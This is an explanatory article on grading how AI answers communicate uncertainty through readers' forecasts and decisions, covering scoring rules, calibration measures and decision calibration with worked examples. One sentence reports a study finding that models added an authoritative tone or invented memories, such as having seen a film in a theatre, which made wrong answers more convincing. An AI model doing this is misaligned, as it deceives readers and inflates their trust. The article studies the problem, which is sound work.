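# Judging how AI text communicates uncertainty by readers' beliefs and decisions

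## What does it mean to grade an AI answer by its readers?

The wording of a language model's answer gives readers some signal of how far to trust it. "It opened in 1931" and "I think it opened in 1931, though I'm not certain" give the same date but invite different amounts of trust. Most evaluations judge that signal from the text itself. Reader-based evaluation instead measures how accurate a reader's probabilities are after reading the answer, or how well the reader's choices turn out. The reader can be a person or a model that stands in for one, called a simulated reader.

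Meteorologists faced a similar problem much earlier. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between the forecast and the weather that follows, and value is the benefit that decision makers get from using it. A forecast can easily have quality without much value, or value without much quality. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization's online guide to checking forecasts, gives an example of each. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. In the opposite case, a weather model predicts isolated thunderstorms, which arrive in the right region but miss the predicted spots. The prediction would score poorly on most standard measures, but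 a forecaster can still use it to write a useful public forecast.

A rain forecast usually includes a probability, so all its readers start from the same number. An AI answer in prose rarely includes one, so each reader has to turn "probably", or a confident tone, into a degree of belief, and two readers may arrive at different degrees.

### From question to outcome

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, formalized the whole process to train a model on it, with a doctor as the reader. The doctor asks a model for a clinical note on a patient (the query, q), and the model writes one (the text, z). Later the doctor has to work out which condition the patient has (the question, x). From the question and the note, the doctor forms a forecast f(x, z), a probability for each possible answer, say 20% for condition A and 80% for condition B. The doctor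 then picks a treatment (a), and the true answer (y) determines how well it works.

To choose a treatment, the doctor also needs a payoff function, a rule that gives the gain or loss from each action in each state of the world. Machine-learning papers tend to flip the sign and call it a loss function. The ideal doctor calculates the expected payoff of each treatment under the forecast and chooses the treatment with the highest. Two doctors with the same forecast can reasonably choose differently if their losses from mistakes differ. People also differ in their tolerance for risk, so Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, expect them to act differently on the same hedged answer.

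A grader can step in at any link:

- At the text, the grader can count hedges, check claims, or ask whether the wording matches the model's own confidence, which is close to Murphy's consistency.
- Between text and forecast, the grader can ask what the wording does to belief. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines how decisive a claim sounds as the probability a reader would assign to it from the language alone, and has a language model estimate that probability.
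- Once the truth is known, the grader can score the reader's forecast against it. This is Murphy's quality, moved from the forecaster to the reader.
- After the choice, the grader can add up the payoffs and compare them with what the reader would have earned without the text. This is Murphy's value.

A good result at one link does not guarantee a good result at the next. A reader can hold accurate probabilities and still choose badly. A reader who is 95% sure of something that deserves 85% is overconfident, but the error does not change the decision if both probabilities lead to the same action.

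### Grading the text alone

A hedge is any wording or number that expresses a degree of confidence in a claim, such as "probably", "I'm certain" or "60%". Linguists often use the word only for markers that weaken a claim and call those that strengthen it "strengtheners". For grading, one word can cover both, because both indicate how much to believe the claim.

The simplest way to grade hedging is to count words and phrases such as "might", "perhaps" and "I think". A count can expose a large mismatch between how often a model is wrong and how often it hedges. When the Columbia Journalism Review had chatbots identify news articles from snippets in March 2025, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses, as Ulmer and colleagues recount. But the result depends heavily on what is counted as a hedge. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency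 Levels* reports some disclaimer or referral advice in 99% of medical answers. An earlier study of ChatGPT on hepatitis B, which used a narrower definition, found disclaimers in 10.8% to 13.1%. Newer models may explain part of the gap. Word lists also count words that aren't hedges. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that its own count includes "may" as permission and "could" as ability, which makes the rate an upper bound on real hedging.

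Including many hedges doesn't help readers if the hedges are in the wrong places. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* covers ten invented eye emergencies. Across these cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases is a small sample, but on this evidence a patient could not have used the disclaimer as a warning.

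Checking only whether each claim is true ignores the answer's hedges. Tools such as FActScore split a long answer into small claims and check each against an outside source. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNCLE* that such studies do not examine whether an answer expresses uncertainty, or whether it does so accurately. A false claim with a clear warning can therefore lower the model's score as much as one stated without any warning.

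The remaining approach compares the stated confidence with the claim's accuracy. If a model gives a probability of 80% to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them should be true. This match between probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes its version from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. When the forecaster gives a probability t of rain, it should rain on about a fraction t of those days. The same test works for readers, so about 70% of the answers they believe at 70% should be right.

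When an answer expresses confidence in words instead of numbers, the grader must first decide what the words mean, and people disagree about that. Studies cited by Ulmer and colleagues put "possible" anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected hedged answers in seven languages and had native speakers mark the lowest and highest confidence that the model seemed to have in each answer. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. The phrases differed between languages, so some of that gap may come from the wording rather than the readers. Still, a single number per phrase looks like a poor summary when one annotator's range typically spans more than twenty points.

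Even those ranges describe how sure the model sounded, which can differ from the reader's own forecast. A reader may think a sentence expresses 90% confidence but, from experience with chatbots, give the claim only a 60% chance of being true.

### From single claims to readers' forecasts

The comparison of wording with accuracy goes back to *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* by Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022). They called a chatbot linguistically calibrated if the confidence or doubt in its words matches how likely its answer is to be right or wrong. They gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk, and crowdworkers labelled each reply for how confident it sounded and whether it was correct. BlenderBot was right about 5% of the time and sounded confident in nearly 30% of its replies. Of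 the confident replies, 13.7% were right.

To fix this, Mielke and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate, from the chatbot's internal states, how likely a reply was to be correct. They then trained the chatbot to rephrase a reply as confident or doubtful on command, and used the predictor's estimate to choose between them. Afterwards, 38.9% of the confident answers were right. Overall accuracy rose only from 4.8% to 5.1%, so almost all of the improvement came from the wording.

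In the paper's cross-tabulation of the labels, 1,062 of 3,793 test replies sounded confident before the repair and 72 did after it. At the reported rates, roughly 145 of the confident answers were right and 917 wrong before the repair, compared with 28 right and 44 wrong after it. A person who acts only on confident answers would have avoided most of the errors but also lost most of the correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does to this person, which a comparison of wording with accuracy doesn't measure.

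BlenderBot's replies could be treated as single claims, each with one tone and one correct answer. An answer of several paragraphs contains some right claims and some wrong ones, which is why *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls a single uncertainty score for the whole response "both impractical and undesirable." The usual solution is to divide the text into smaller parts and grade each one. *LoVeC* (2025), for example, describes a model that attaches a confidence score to each sentence, so that the grader can compare each score with whether the sentence is true.

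Cutting up the text can make models hard to compare. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking models to introduce the film *The Godfather*. One model may dwell on the plot and another on the awards, so they hedge about different things, often details that hardly matter. Yang and colleagues therefore prescribe what the answer must cover, such as the director, the release date and the running time, each with a known correct value. This makes models comparable, but the researchers have to decide in advance what a reader wants to know.

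Real readers bring their own questions to a text, often after it has been written. One person reads a biography to find out where its subject was born, another to find out which companies the subject founded. An average over all the claims gives the text the same grade for both readers, although the first gains nothing from careful hedges about the companies. Some questions also depend on several claims at once. If a reader needs two independent facts and each is stated with 80% confidence, the reader should be 64% confident that both are true, a figure that appears nowhere in the text. Band and colleagues therefore argue that a long answer has no single confidence or correctness to compare, because it holds information for many possible later questions.

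In 2024 two groups judged calibration by the reader's beliefs rather than by the text. Band and colleagues redefined a linguistically calibrated model as one whose text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) likewise aimed for calibrated belief in a listener. The older definition is still a special case for single claims. The change helps considerably with long answers, because once the grader fixes a later question, the reader's forecast is an ordinary set of probabilities over that question's possible answers, however long the text is. The reader's forecast is also affected by signals that no list of hedges contains. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models added an authoritative tone or an invented memory of seeing a film in a theatre, and such details can make a wrong answer more convincing.

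Readers' answers can be used to grade a text even when readers don't give probabilities. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of generated science news, people and simulated readers answer questions before and after reading an article, and the article's grade is the gain in accuracy. In the second round, the simulated readers can use only a short memory trace, because a model that could still see the article could copy the answers from it.

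Grading an AI answer by its readers takes more setup than grading the text alone, which requires only the text and the facts. Someone must also choose a reader, a question and, if the grade counts readers' decisions, a payoff function.

### A running example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It can sort its answers into a stronger half, where 45 of 50 (90%) are right, and a weaker half, where 25 of 50 (50%) are right. It can present the same 100 answers in three styles.

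- The plain style has no hedges, and it leaves readers 95% sure of every answer.
- The blanket hedge puts the same caution on everything, and it leaves readers 70% sure of every answer.
- The graded style varies its wording, and it leaves readers 90% sure of each answer in the stronger half and 50% sure of each answer in the weaker half.

The example stipulates these beliefs. It assumes that all readers react alike and know nothing about the questions beforehand, which is not true of real readers.

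For each answer the reader either acts on it or leaves it alone. Acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong answer loses L, and not acting gains 0. A reader who believes an answer with probability p therefore expects p − (1 − p)L from acting. That is better than nothing when

p > L / (1 + L).

The quantity on the right is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting on a claim has a higher expected payoff than not acting. If an error loses as much as a success gains (L = 1), the threshold is 50%. At L = 3 it is 75%, and at L = 9 it is 90%. A reader who is 70% sure should act only in the first case.

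*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the same arithmetic to a model that must choose between answering a test question and writing "I don't know". The tester states a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, a penalty equivalent to L. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The paper says the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm differs with the problem, the application and the users. It instead accepts thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary, as long as the instructions state them. The harm to readers of AI answers also varies, from a disappointing film to a wrong dose of medicine, so L has no fixed value in the example.

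## How does a scoring rule grade what a reader believes?

A reader's decision depends on L, but a grader can score the reader's forecast without knowing L. A scoring rule calculates the score using only the probability the reader gave to a claim and whether the claim was true. Some rules that look sensible give the best score to the wrong beliefs.

Brier (1950), working at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters often find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather. They may then predict something they don't expect, which Brier called "playing the system". He proposed a score under which forecasters gain nothing by doing this.

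### Proper and improper rules

Let p be the reader's probability that an answer is right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its modern form for yes/no questions, the Brier score is

(p − y)².

Lower is better. A reader who is 95% sure scores 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so with two outcomes it gives exactly twice this number.)

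Now suppose that answers like this one are right with chance q. (Here q is a chance, not the query from the doctor example.) The reader's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The reader can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the reader gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007) call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

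The logarithmic score, or log score, is also strictly proper. As a penalty, it is −ln p if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong, so the reader who is 95% confident gets 0.05 or 3.00. The expected penalty is lowest where its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero, which again happens only at p = q.

The absolute difference |p − y| is simpler than the Brier score, but it rewards readers for exaggerating their confidence. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p, a straight line in p, so the best report is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when q is below. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a reader who honestly reports 70% expects a score of 0.42, while one who claims certainty expects a better (lower) score of 0.30.

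This matters even if every reader is honest, because the grade goes to the text. In the running example, the absolute difference is 0.32 for the plain style, 0.34 for the graded style and 0.42 for the blanket hedge. Lower is better, so the plain style gets the best grade, even though it leaves readers 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. A developer who trained a model on this grade would be training it to make readers overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the reward version of this grade, called the linear score, and warn that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

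Accuracy is a milder case. It counts a reader as correct whenever they think the right answer is more likely than not, so 51% confidence in that answer scores the same as 99%. All three styles get 70% accuracy. No report has a better expected score than the true probability, but many others do equally well, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore accepts accuracy as a sanity check on yes/no questions but not as the main measure.

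There are infinitely many proper rules, and a representation by Leonard Savage (1971), which Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous, describes how to build them. Take any convex curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1 (a curve that bends upwards, like a bowl), and reward a report p with

G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the answer is right, and

G(p) − pG′(p) if it is wrong,

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. When the true chance is q, the expected reward works out to G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). That is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so the reader does best with the line that touches the curve at q itself, which means reporting q. The curve G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score. The shape of the curve determines how much each error costs, and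 a later section interprets that choice as a choice of which decisions matter.

### Splitting the score into parts

Readers of the plain style score 0.0025 on each of 70 answers and 0.9025 on each of the other 30, for an average Brier score of 0.2725. The blanket hedge averages 0.21. The graded style averages 0.09 on the stronger half of the answers and 0.25 on the weaker half, which gives 0.17 overall.

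These totals put the styles in a sensible order but don't explain the differences. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

The calculation starts by grouping answers that readers believed equally. Calibration error is the squared gap between readers' belief in a group's answers and the share of those answers that are right, averaged over all answers. Murphy calls this "reliability", although a high value is bad. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

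| | Plain | Blanket hedge | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.2725 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Log score (as a penalty) | 0.935 | 0.611 | 0.509 |

The plain style has only one group, where belief and accuracy differ by 25 percentage points, so the squared gap is 0.25² = 0.0625. The graded style has two groups, each with an accuracy 20 points from the overall 70%, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04.

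Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the parts more simply by replacing each belief with the share of right answers in its group. The calibration error is how much this correction improves the score. The resolution is how much better the corrected beliefs score than those of a reader who gives every answer the overall share of right answers.

Correcting the plain style's readers in this way lowers their belief from 95% to 70%, as the blanket hedge does. Readers could make the same correction themselves once they learned that this model is right 70% of the time. They could not get the graded style's 0.04 that way, because they would need to know which answers belong to the weaker half. Zhu and Ebert write in their material on forecast verification that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle, but it can't improve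 resolution.

Brier's data include forecasts that needed this repair. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and 50% of the time when it was 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but gave probabilities that were much too high, so Brier advised adjusting the scale.

According to Siegert, Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that the same split works for every proper score. For the log score, the plain style's calibration error is 0.324 and the graded style's resolution is 0.102.

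Base-rate uncertainty makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125 (lower is better). Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.1. Meteorologists often report improvement over a reference forecast instead. The graded style scores 19% better than a constant forecast of 70%. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

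A further problem with AI answers is that the base rate is the model's own accuracy, so a model whose answers are nearly useless can still score well. If a model is right 10% of the time and leaves its readers 10% sure of every answer, its Brier score is 0.09, far better than the graded style's 0.17. The scores in the table are comparable only because all three styles present the same 100 answers.

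### Expected calibration error

Many evaluations of language models report calibration on its own, usually as expected calibration error (ECE). The grader sorts forecasts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

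Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. Band and colleagues apply this formula to readers and call the result reader ECE. Confidence is the probability a reader gives to their top answer, and accuracy is how often that answer is right. They use 20 bins for simulated readers' answers to questions and 10 in their other tests.

The plain style has an ECE of 0.25. The blanket hedge and the graded style both have a perfect 0, although only the graded style helps readers tell stronger answers from weaker ones. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the general point that a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is the best possible predictor. Calibration therefore needs a companion measure. Accuracy is a common choice, but it can't separate these three styles because all are 70% accurate. A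 reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, does separate them, showing the blanket hedge as one point on the diagonal and the graded style as two. Band and colleagues use these diagrams to check for this collapse to the average. Resolution and the full Brier score also detect it, each with a single number.

ECE sometimes gives the more useful forecast a worse grade. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical papal conclave with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favourites becomes pope, a rate of 20% instead of the forecast 10%, so this forecaster's ECE is about 0.01. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the better-informed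 forecaster, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose half the readers in a bin are 82% sure, the other half are 98% sure, and both halves are right 90% of the time. Average confidence in the bin is 90%, so the measured error is zero, although every reader is off by 8 points. Binning also affects Murphy's three parts. Siegert notes that they no longer add up exactly to the Brier score when a grader puts different forecasts in the same bin.

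Removing the bins does not solve the problem. Suppose the blanket hedge left readers 70.001% sure of the right answers and 69.999% sure of the wrong ones. Without bins, these are two separate groups, one always right and the other always wrong, so ECE rises from 0 to about 0.42, while the Brier score stays at about 0.21. Gopalan and Hu list stability under such tiny changes among the properties a good calibration measure should have, and ECE lacks it.

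### When a reader rules out the truth

If the plain style left its readers 100% sure instead of 95%, its Brier score would rise only to 0.30, but its log score would be infinite. A single wrong answer among the hundred would be enough, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Band and colleagues do not use log loss to evaluate their models because their readers, human and simulated, can give the true answer a probability of zero.

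One remedy is to move extreme probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 before scoring. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, limit forecasts to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which caps the penalty at about 6.9. They acknowledge that this reduces the penalty for extreme overconfidence. The grade also depends partly on the grader's choice of limits. The readers who are 100% sure would get an average log score of 2.07 with these limits, but 1.39 with limits of 0.01 and 0.99. The rule also stops being strictly proper near 0 and 1, since a reader who believes the probability is 0.0001 loses nothing by reporting zero.

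Mistakes in the answer key are another reason for caution. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of deciding the answers to forecasting questions. If 2% of the key is wrong, a reader who is certain of a true fact will sometimes be marked wrong, and one such case makes the reader's average log score infinitely bad. Readers can then get a better log score by avoiding probabilities of 0 and 1 than by reporting what they know.

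The Brier score therefore seems safer as the main measure for readers' forecasts, reported alongside a log score with a stated limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score.

The choice of rule can matter for training too. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one open model to forecast news events, using a different strictly proper rule as the reward for each. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, at 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score. The log-trained copy had the lowest ECE, at 0.043 against 0.057 for the Brier-trained copy. A copy trained on a rule that put most of its weight on probabilities near 50% had an ECE of 0.095. All the rules have the same ideal report, but the trained models did not all end up equally close to it.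 The main comparison had one training run per rule, so the small differences could be chance.

### Forecasts over open-ended answers

The Brier score also works when a reader weighs several possible answers instead of judging one as right or wrong. A doctor choosing between conditions gives each a probability, and the score is the sum of the squared errors over all of them, as in Brier's original formula. Suppose the doctor gives 50% to condition A, 30% to B and 20% to C. The score is 0.38 if the patient has A, 0.78 if it's B and 0.98 if it's C.

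Some questions, such as "Where was she born?", have thousands of possible answers, too many for a reader to assign a probability to each. Band and colleagues use a trained model to stand in for the reader. It first extracts every candidate answer from the text, then gives each candidate a probability and all other answers zero. Because it assigns these probabilities separately, they may not add up to 100%. The log score depends only on the probability of the true answer, so a reader could give every candidate 100% and get a perfect score whenever the truth was among them. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the total and 100%, and they prove that a large enough penalty makes the rule strictly proper again.

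A simpler method asks for one best guess and its probability. On multiple-choice questions, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast events, records only the chosen option and a confidence c. The Brier score is (1 − c)² if the choice is right and c² if it is wrong, which *WorldReasoner* describes as a reduced multiclass rule. By itself, this score would give a perfect 0 to an agent that chose an obviously wrong option and reported zero confidence. *WorldReasoner* also reports accuracy, which would be low for an agent that did this repeatedly.

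Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, close the loophole by changing the score. A guess with probability p gets 1 − (1 − p)² if it is right and −p² if it is wrong, so higher is better and a guess with no confidence scores 0. This equals the guess's correctness (1 or 0) minus its Brier score. They note that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same score as a training reward and shows that it is proper. A forecaster does best by naming the most likely answer and reporting its probability honestly. In the running example, the styles would average 0.4275, 0.49 and 0.53, in the same order as before. The model that is right 10% of the time, and whose readers know it, would fall from first place to last, with an average of 0.01.

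Asking for only one guess leaves out the reader's other beliefs. If the doctor names A at 50% and is wrong, the score is −0.25 whether the patient has B or C. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to collect every guess with a probability above zero. A grader who does this could add a "none of these" option, but would have to fix the list of answers in advance. Otherwise a reader could list nothing, put 100% on "none of these" and always be right.

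Grading a free-form answer also requires deciding whether it matches the truth. Chandak and colleagues use a language model to compare meanings, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" count as the same person. When they checked 207 questions by hand, they agreed with the model in over 95% of cases. The remaining few percent are errors in the answer key, which affect the log score as described earlier.

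### Paying readers for honest forecasts

A simulated reader reports whatever its instructions ask for, but people may need a reason to think carefully about a number. A grader can pay them using a proper scoring rule, such as one dollar minus the Brier score. A reader who is 70% confident in an answer then expects 79 cents from reporting 70%, about 73 cents from reporting 95%, and 70 cents from claiming certainty. Reporting 75% lowers the expected payment by only a quarter of a cent, so the payment discourages large exaggerations much more than careless rounding.

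The argument assumes that readers want the highest average payment, but a cautious reader may accept a lower average for a safer payment. Reporting 50% guarantees 75 cents, while reporting 70% pays 91 cents or 51 cents depending on the outcome. A reader whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment would report about 65% while believing 70%. The grader would then see underconfidence and might blame the hedges in the text. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* stresses that a researcher must know a person's whole attitude to uncertainty before a proper rule can reveal their beliefs.

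Each reader's payment should depend on their score rather than their rank. A prize for the best forecaster encourages people to take risks that might set them apart. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was correct.

Paying readers can also make it harder to measure the effect of the text. Band and colleagues tell their readers to ignore what they already know, so that the forecast depends on the text. But payment under a proper scoring rule gives readers an incentive to use everything they know, including anything they can look up. A grader who wants to pay readers could instead ask for a forecast before and after reading, pay for both, and grade the text by the change in score.

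## When do calibrated beliefs lead to good decisions?

A reader with inaccurate beliefs can still make the right choice. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example with two equally common forecasts, 0.4 and 0.6. The event happens 20% of the time when the forecast is 0.4 and 80% of the time when it is 0.6. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2.

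Suppose a reader who trusts these forecasts can buy a bet that costs c and pays 1 if the event happens. The reader buys when the forecast is above c, so c is the decision threshold. The table shows the average payoff per case for two values of c.

| Price of the bet (c) | Reader buys at | Payoff the reader expects | Payoff the reader gets | Payoff with the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
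| 0.5 | 0.6 only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

At a price of 0.5, the reader loses nothing by trusting the forecasts, because someone who knew the true frequencies would buy in the same cases. At a price of 0.3, the reader also buys when the forecast is 0.4. Those bets pay off only 20% of the time, so each loses 0.1 on average. They make up half of all cases, so the reader loses an average of 0.05 per case by trusting the forecasts.

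In the harmless case, at 0.5, the reader expects to earn 0.05 but earns 0.15. In the harmful case, at 0.3, the reader expects to earn 0.20 and does, but only because the two errors cancel out. A reader can therefore predict their average payoff correctly and still choose badly, so a useful kind of calibration should provide both accurate payoff predictions and good choices.

### Decision calibration

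*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells predictions about skin diseases to many hospitals. The hospitals have different treatments and different losses from mistakes, which the company doesn't know. Each hospital wants to know whether it can act on the predictions as if they were true. The writer of an AI answer is in a similar position to the company, since readers may use the answer for decisions the writer never hears about.

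Let f be the forecast, y the true answer, and ℓ(y, a) the loss from action a when the answer is y. A decision rule δ turns each forecast into an action. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a family of loss functions if

E[ℓ(ỹ, δ(f))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(f))]

for every loss function ℓ in the family and every rule δ that is optimal for some loss function in the family with the same available actions. Here E means the average over all cases, and ỹ is an imaginary answer drawn at random from the forecast. The left side is the loss that someone who believes the forecasts would expect from following the rule. The right side is the loss that they would really have.

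The definition requires the equality to hold for each loss function under the decision rules suited to other loss functions as well as its own, and the betting example shows why. For the bet that costs 0.3, the reader's own rule is to buy every time, and the expected payoff of 0.20 matches the real one. The rule suited to the other bet is to buy only when the forecast is 0.6. If the reader applies that rule to the 0.3 bet, the expected payoff is 0.15 but the real one is 0.25. The equality fails for this pair of bet and rule, so the forecasts are not decision calibrated for a family that contains both bets.

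Zhao and colleagues derive two guarantees from the definition. One, accurate loss estimation, means that people who choose the best action under the forecast know in advance how much they will lose on average. This follows from applying the equality to their decision rule. It is useful when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients.

The other guarantee is no regret, which means that no other rule in the family would have done better. It takes three steps:

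real loss of own rule = expected loss of own rule

≤ expected loss of another rule

= real loss of the other rule.

Both equalities come from decision calibration. The inequality holds because the person's own rule is defined as the best one according to the forecasts. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*.

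In the running example, the plain style violates both. Its readers are 95% sure of every answer, so if an error loses 3 (L = 3), they act on all of them and expect to gain 0.80 per answer. But only 70% of the answers are right, so they lose an average of 0.20 per answer and would have done better to ignore the model. Readers of the blanket hedge are 70% sure, so they correctly expect to lose 0.20 per answer if they act, and they don't act.

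These theorems hold wherever a forecast comes from, so they also apply to forecasts that readers form from text, which is how Band and colleagues use them.

### Which decisions each kind of calibration covers

Calibration can be defined in several ways when a question has more than two possible answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that three common definitions are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of loss functions.

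| Kind of calibration | What has to match | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the top answer and how often it is right | Giving the top answer or saying "I don't know" at a fixed cost |
| Classwise | The probability of each answer, taken separately, and its frequency | Saying yes, no or "I don't know" about one particular answer |
| Distribution | The full set of probabilities and the frequencies of all the answers | All decisions based on the forecast |

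For confidence calibration, suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and "I don't know" costs β, a number between 0 and 1. (The running example has the same choice in different units, with β = 1/(1 + L).) A reader whose top answer has probability u expects to lose 1 − u by giving it, so the reader gives it when u is above 1 − β. Saying "I don't know" always costs β and can't cause a surprise. If r is the chance that the top answer is right, the gap between real and expected loss is therefore

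the sum of (u − r) over cases with u > 1 − β, divided by the number of all cases.

If the forecasts are confidence calibrated, u − r averages zero at every level of confidence, so the gap is zero for every β. Conversely, if the gap is zero for every β, confidence must match accuracy at every level. If the sum is zero for all cases above 70% confidence and for all cases above 71%, it must be zero for the cases in between, and the same holds for any narrower band.

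Under distribution calibration, outcomes among all the cases that share a forecast occur at the frequencies it gives. Any decision rule based on the forecast picks the same action in all of those cases, so the expected loss computed from the forecast matches their actual average loss. Conversely, some decisions have a different best action for every forecast, so if any forecast doesn't match the frequencies, the expected loss will be wrong for some loss function.

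Reader ECE compares confidence in the top answer with accuracy, so even a perfect score supports only the decision whether to use that answer. Suppose a doctor's forecast is always 60% for condition A, 40% for B and 0% for C, but the true frequencies are 60%, 0% and 40%. The doctor's confidence in the top answer, A, is perfectly calibrated. But if a treatment cures only A and B, the doctor expects it to work every time, and it fails for 40% of patients.

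This problem doesn't arise when the only question is whether a claim is true, because the whole forecast is then one number and ordinary calibration is enough for every decision. Gopalan and Hu prove that forecasts are calibrated if and only if, for every possible decision, trusting them gives an average payoff at least as high as any other way of turning them into actions.

Distribution calibration is much harder to check because the number of possible forecasts grows quickly with the number of outcomes. With ten possible conditions and probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 92,378 possible forecasts, and a grader would need many cases of each. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) calls the check impractical "beyond a few dimensions".

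Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the number of actions instead of the kind of loss. A hospital with three treatments, for example, divides all forecasts into three groups, one for each treatment it would choose. It needs the average forecast in each group to match the frequencies in that group, even if some individual forecasts are wrong. Forecasts pass the test if this holds for every division that some loss function could produce. The amount of data the test requires grows only polynomially with the number of actions and possible answers.

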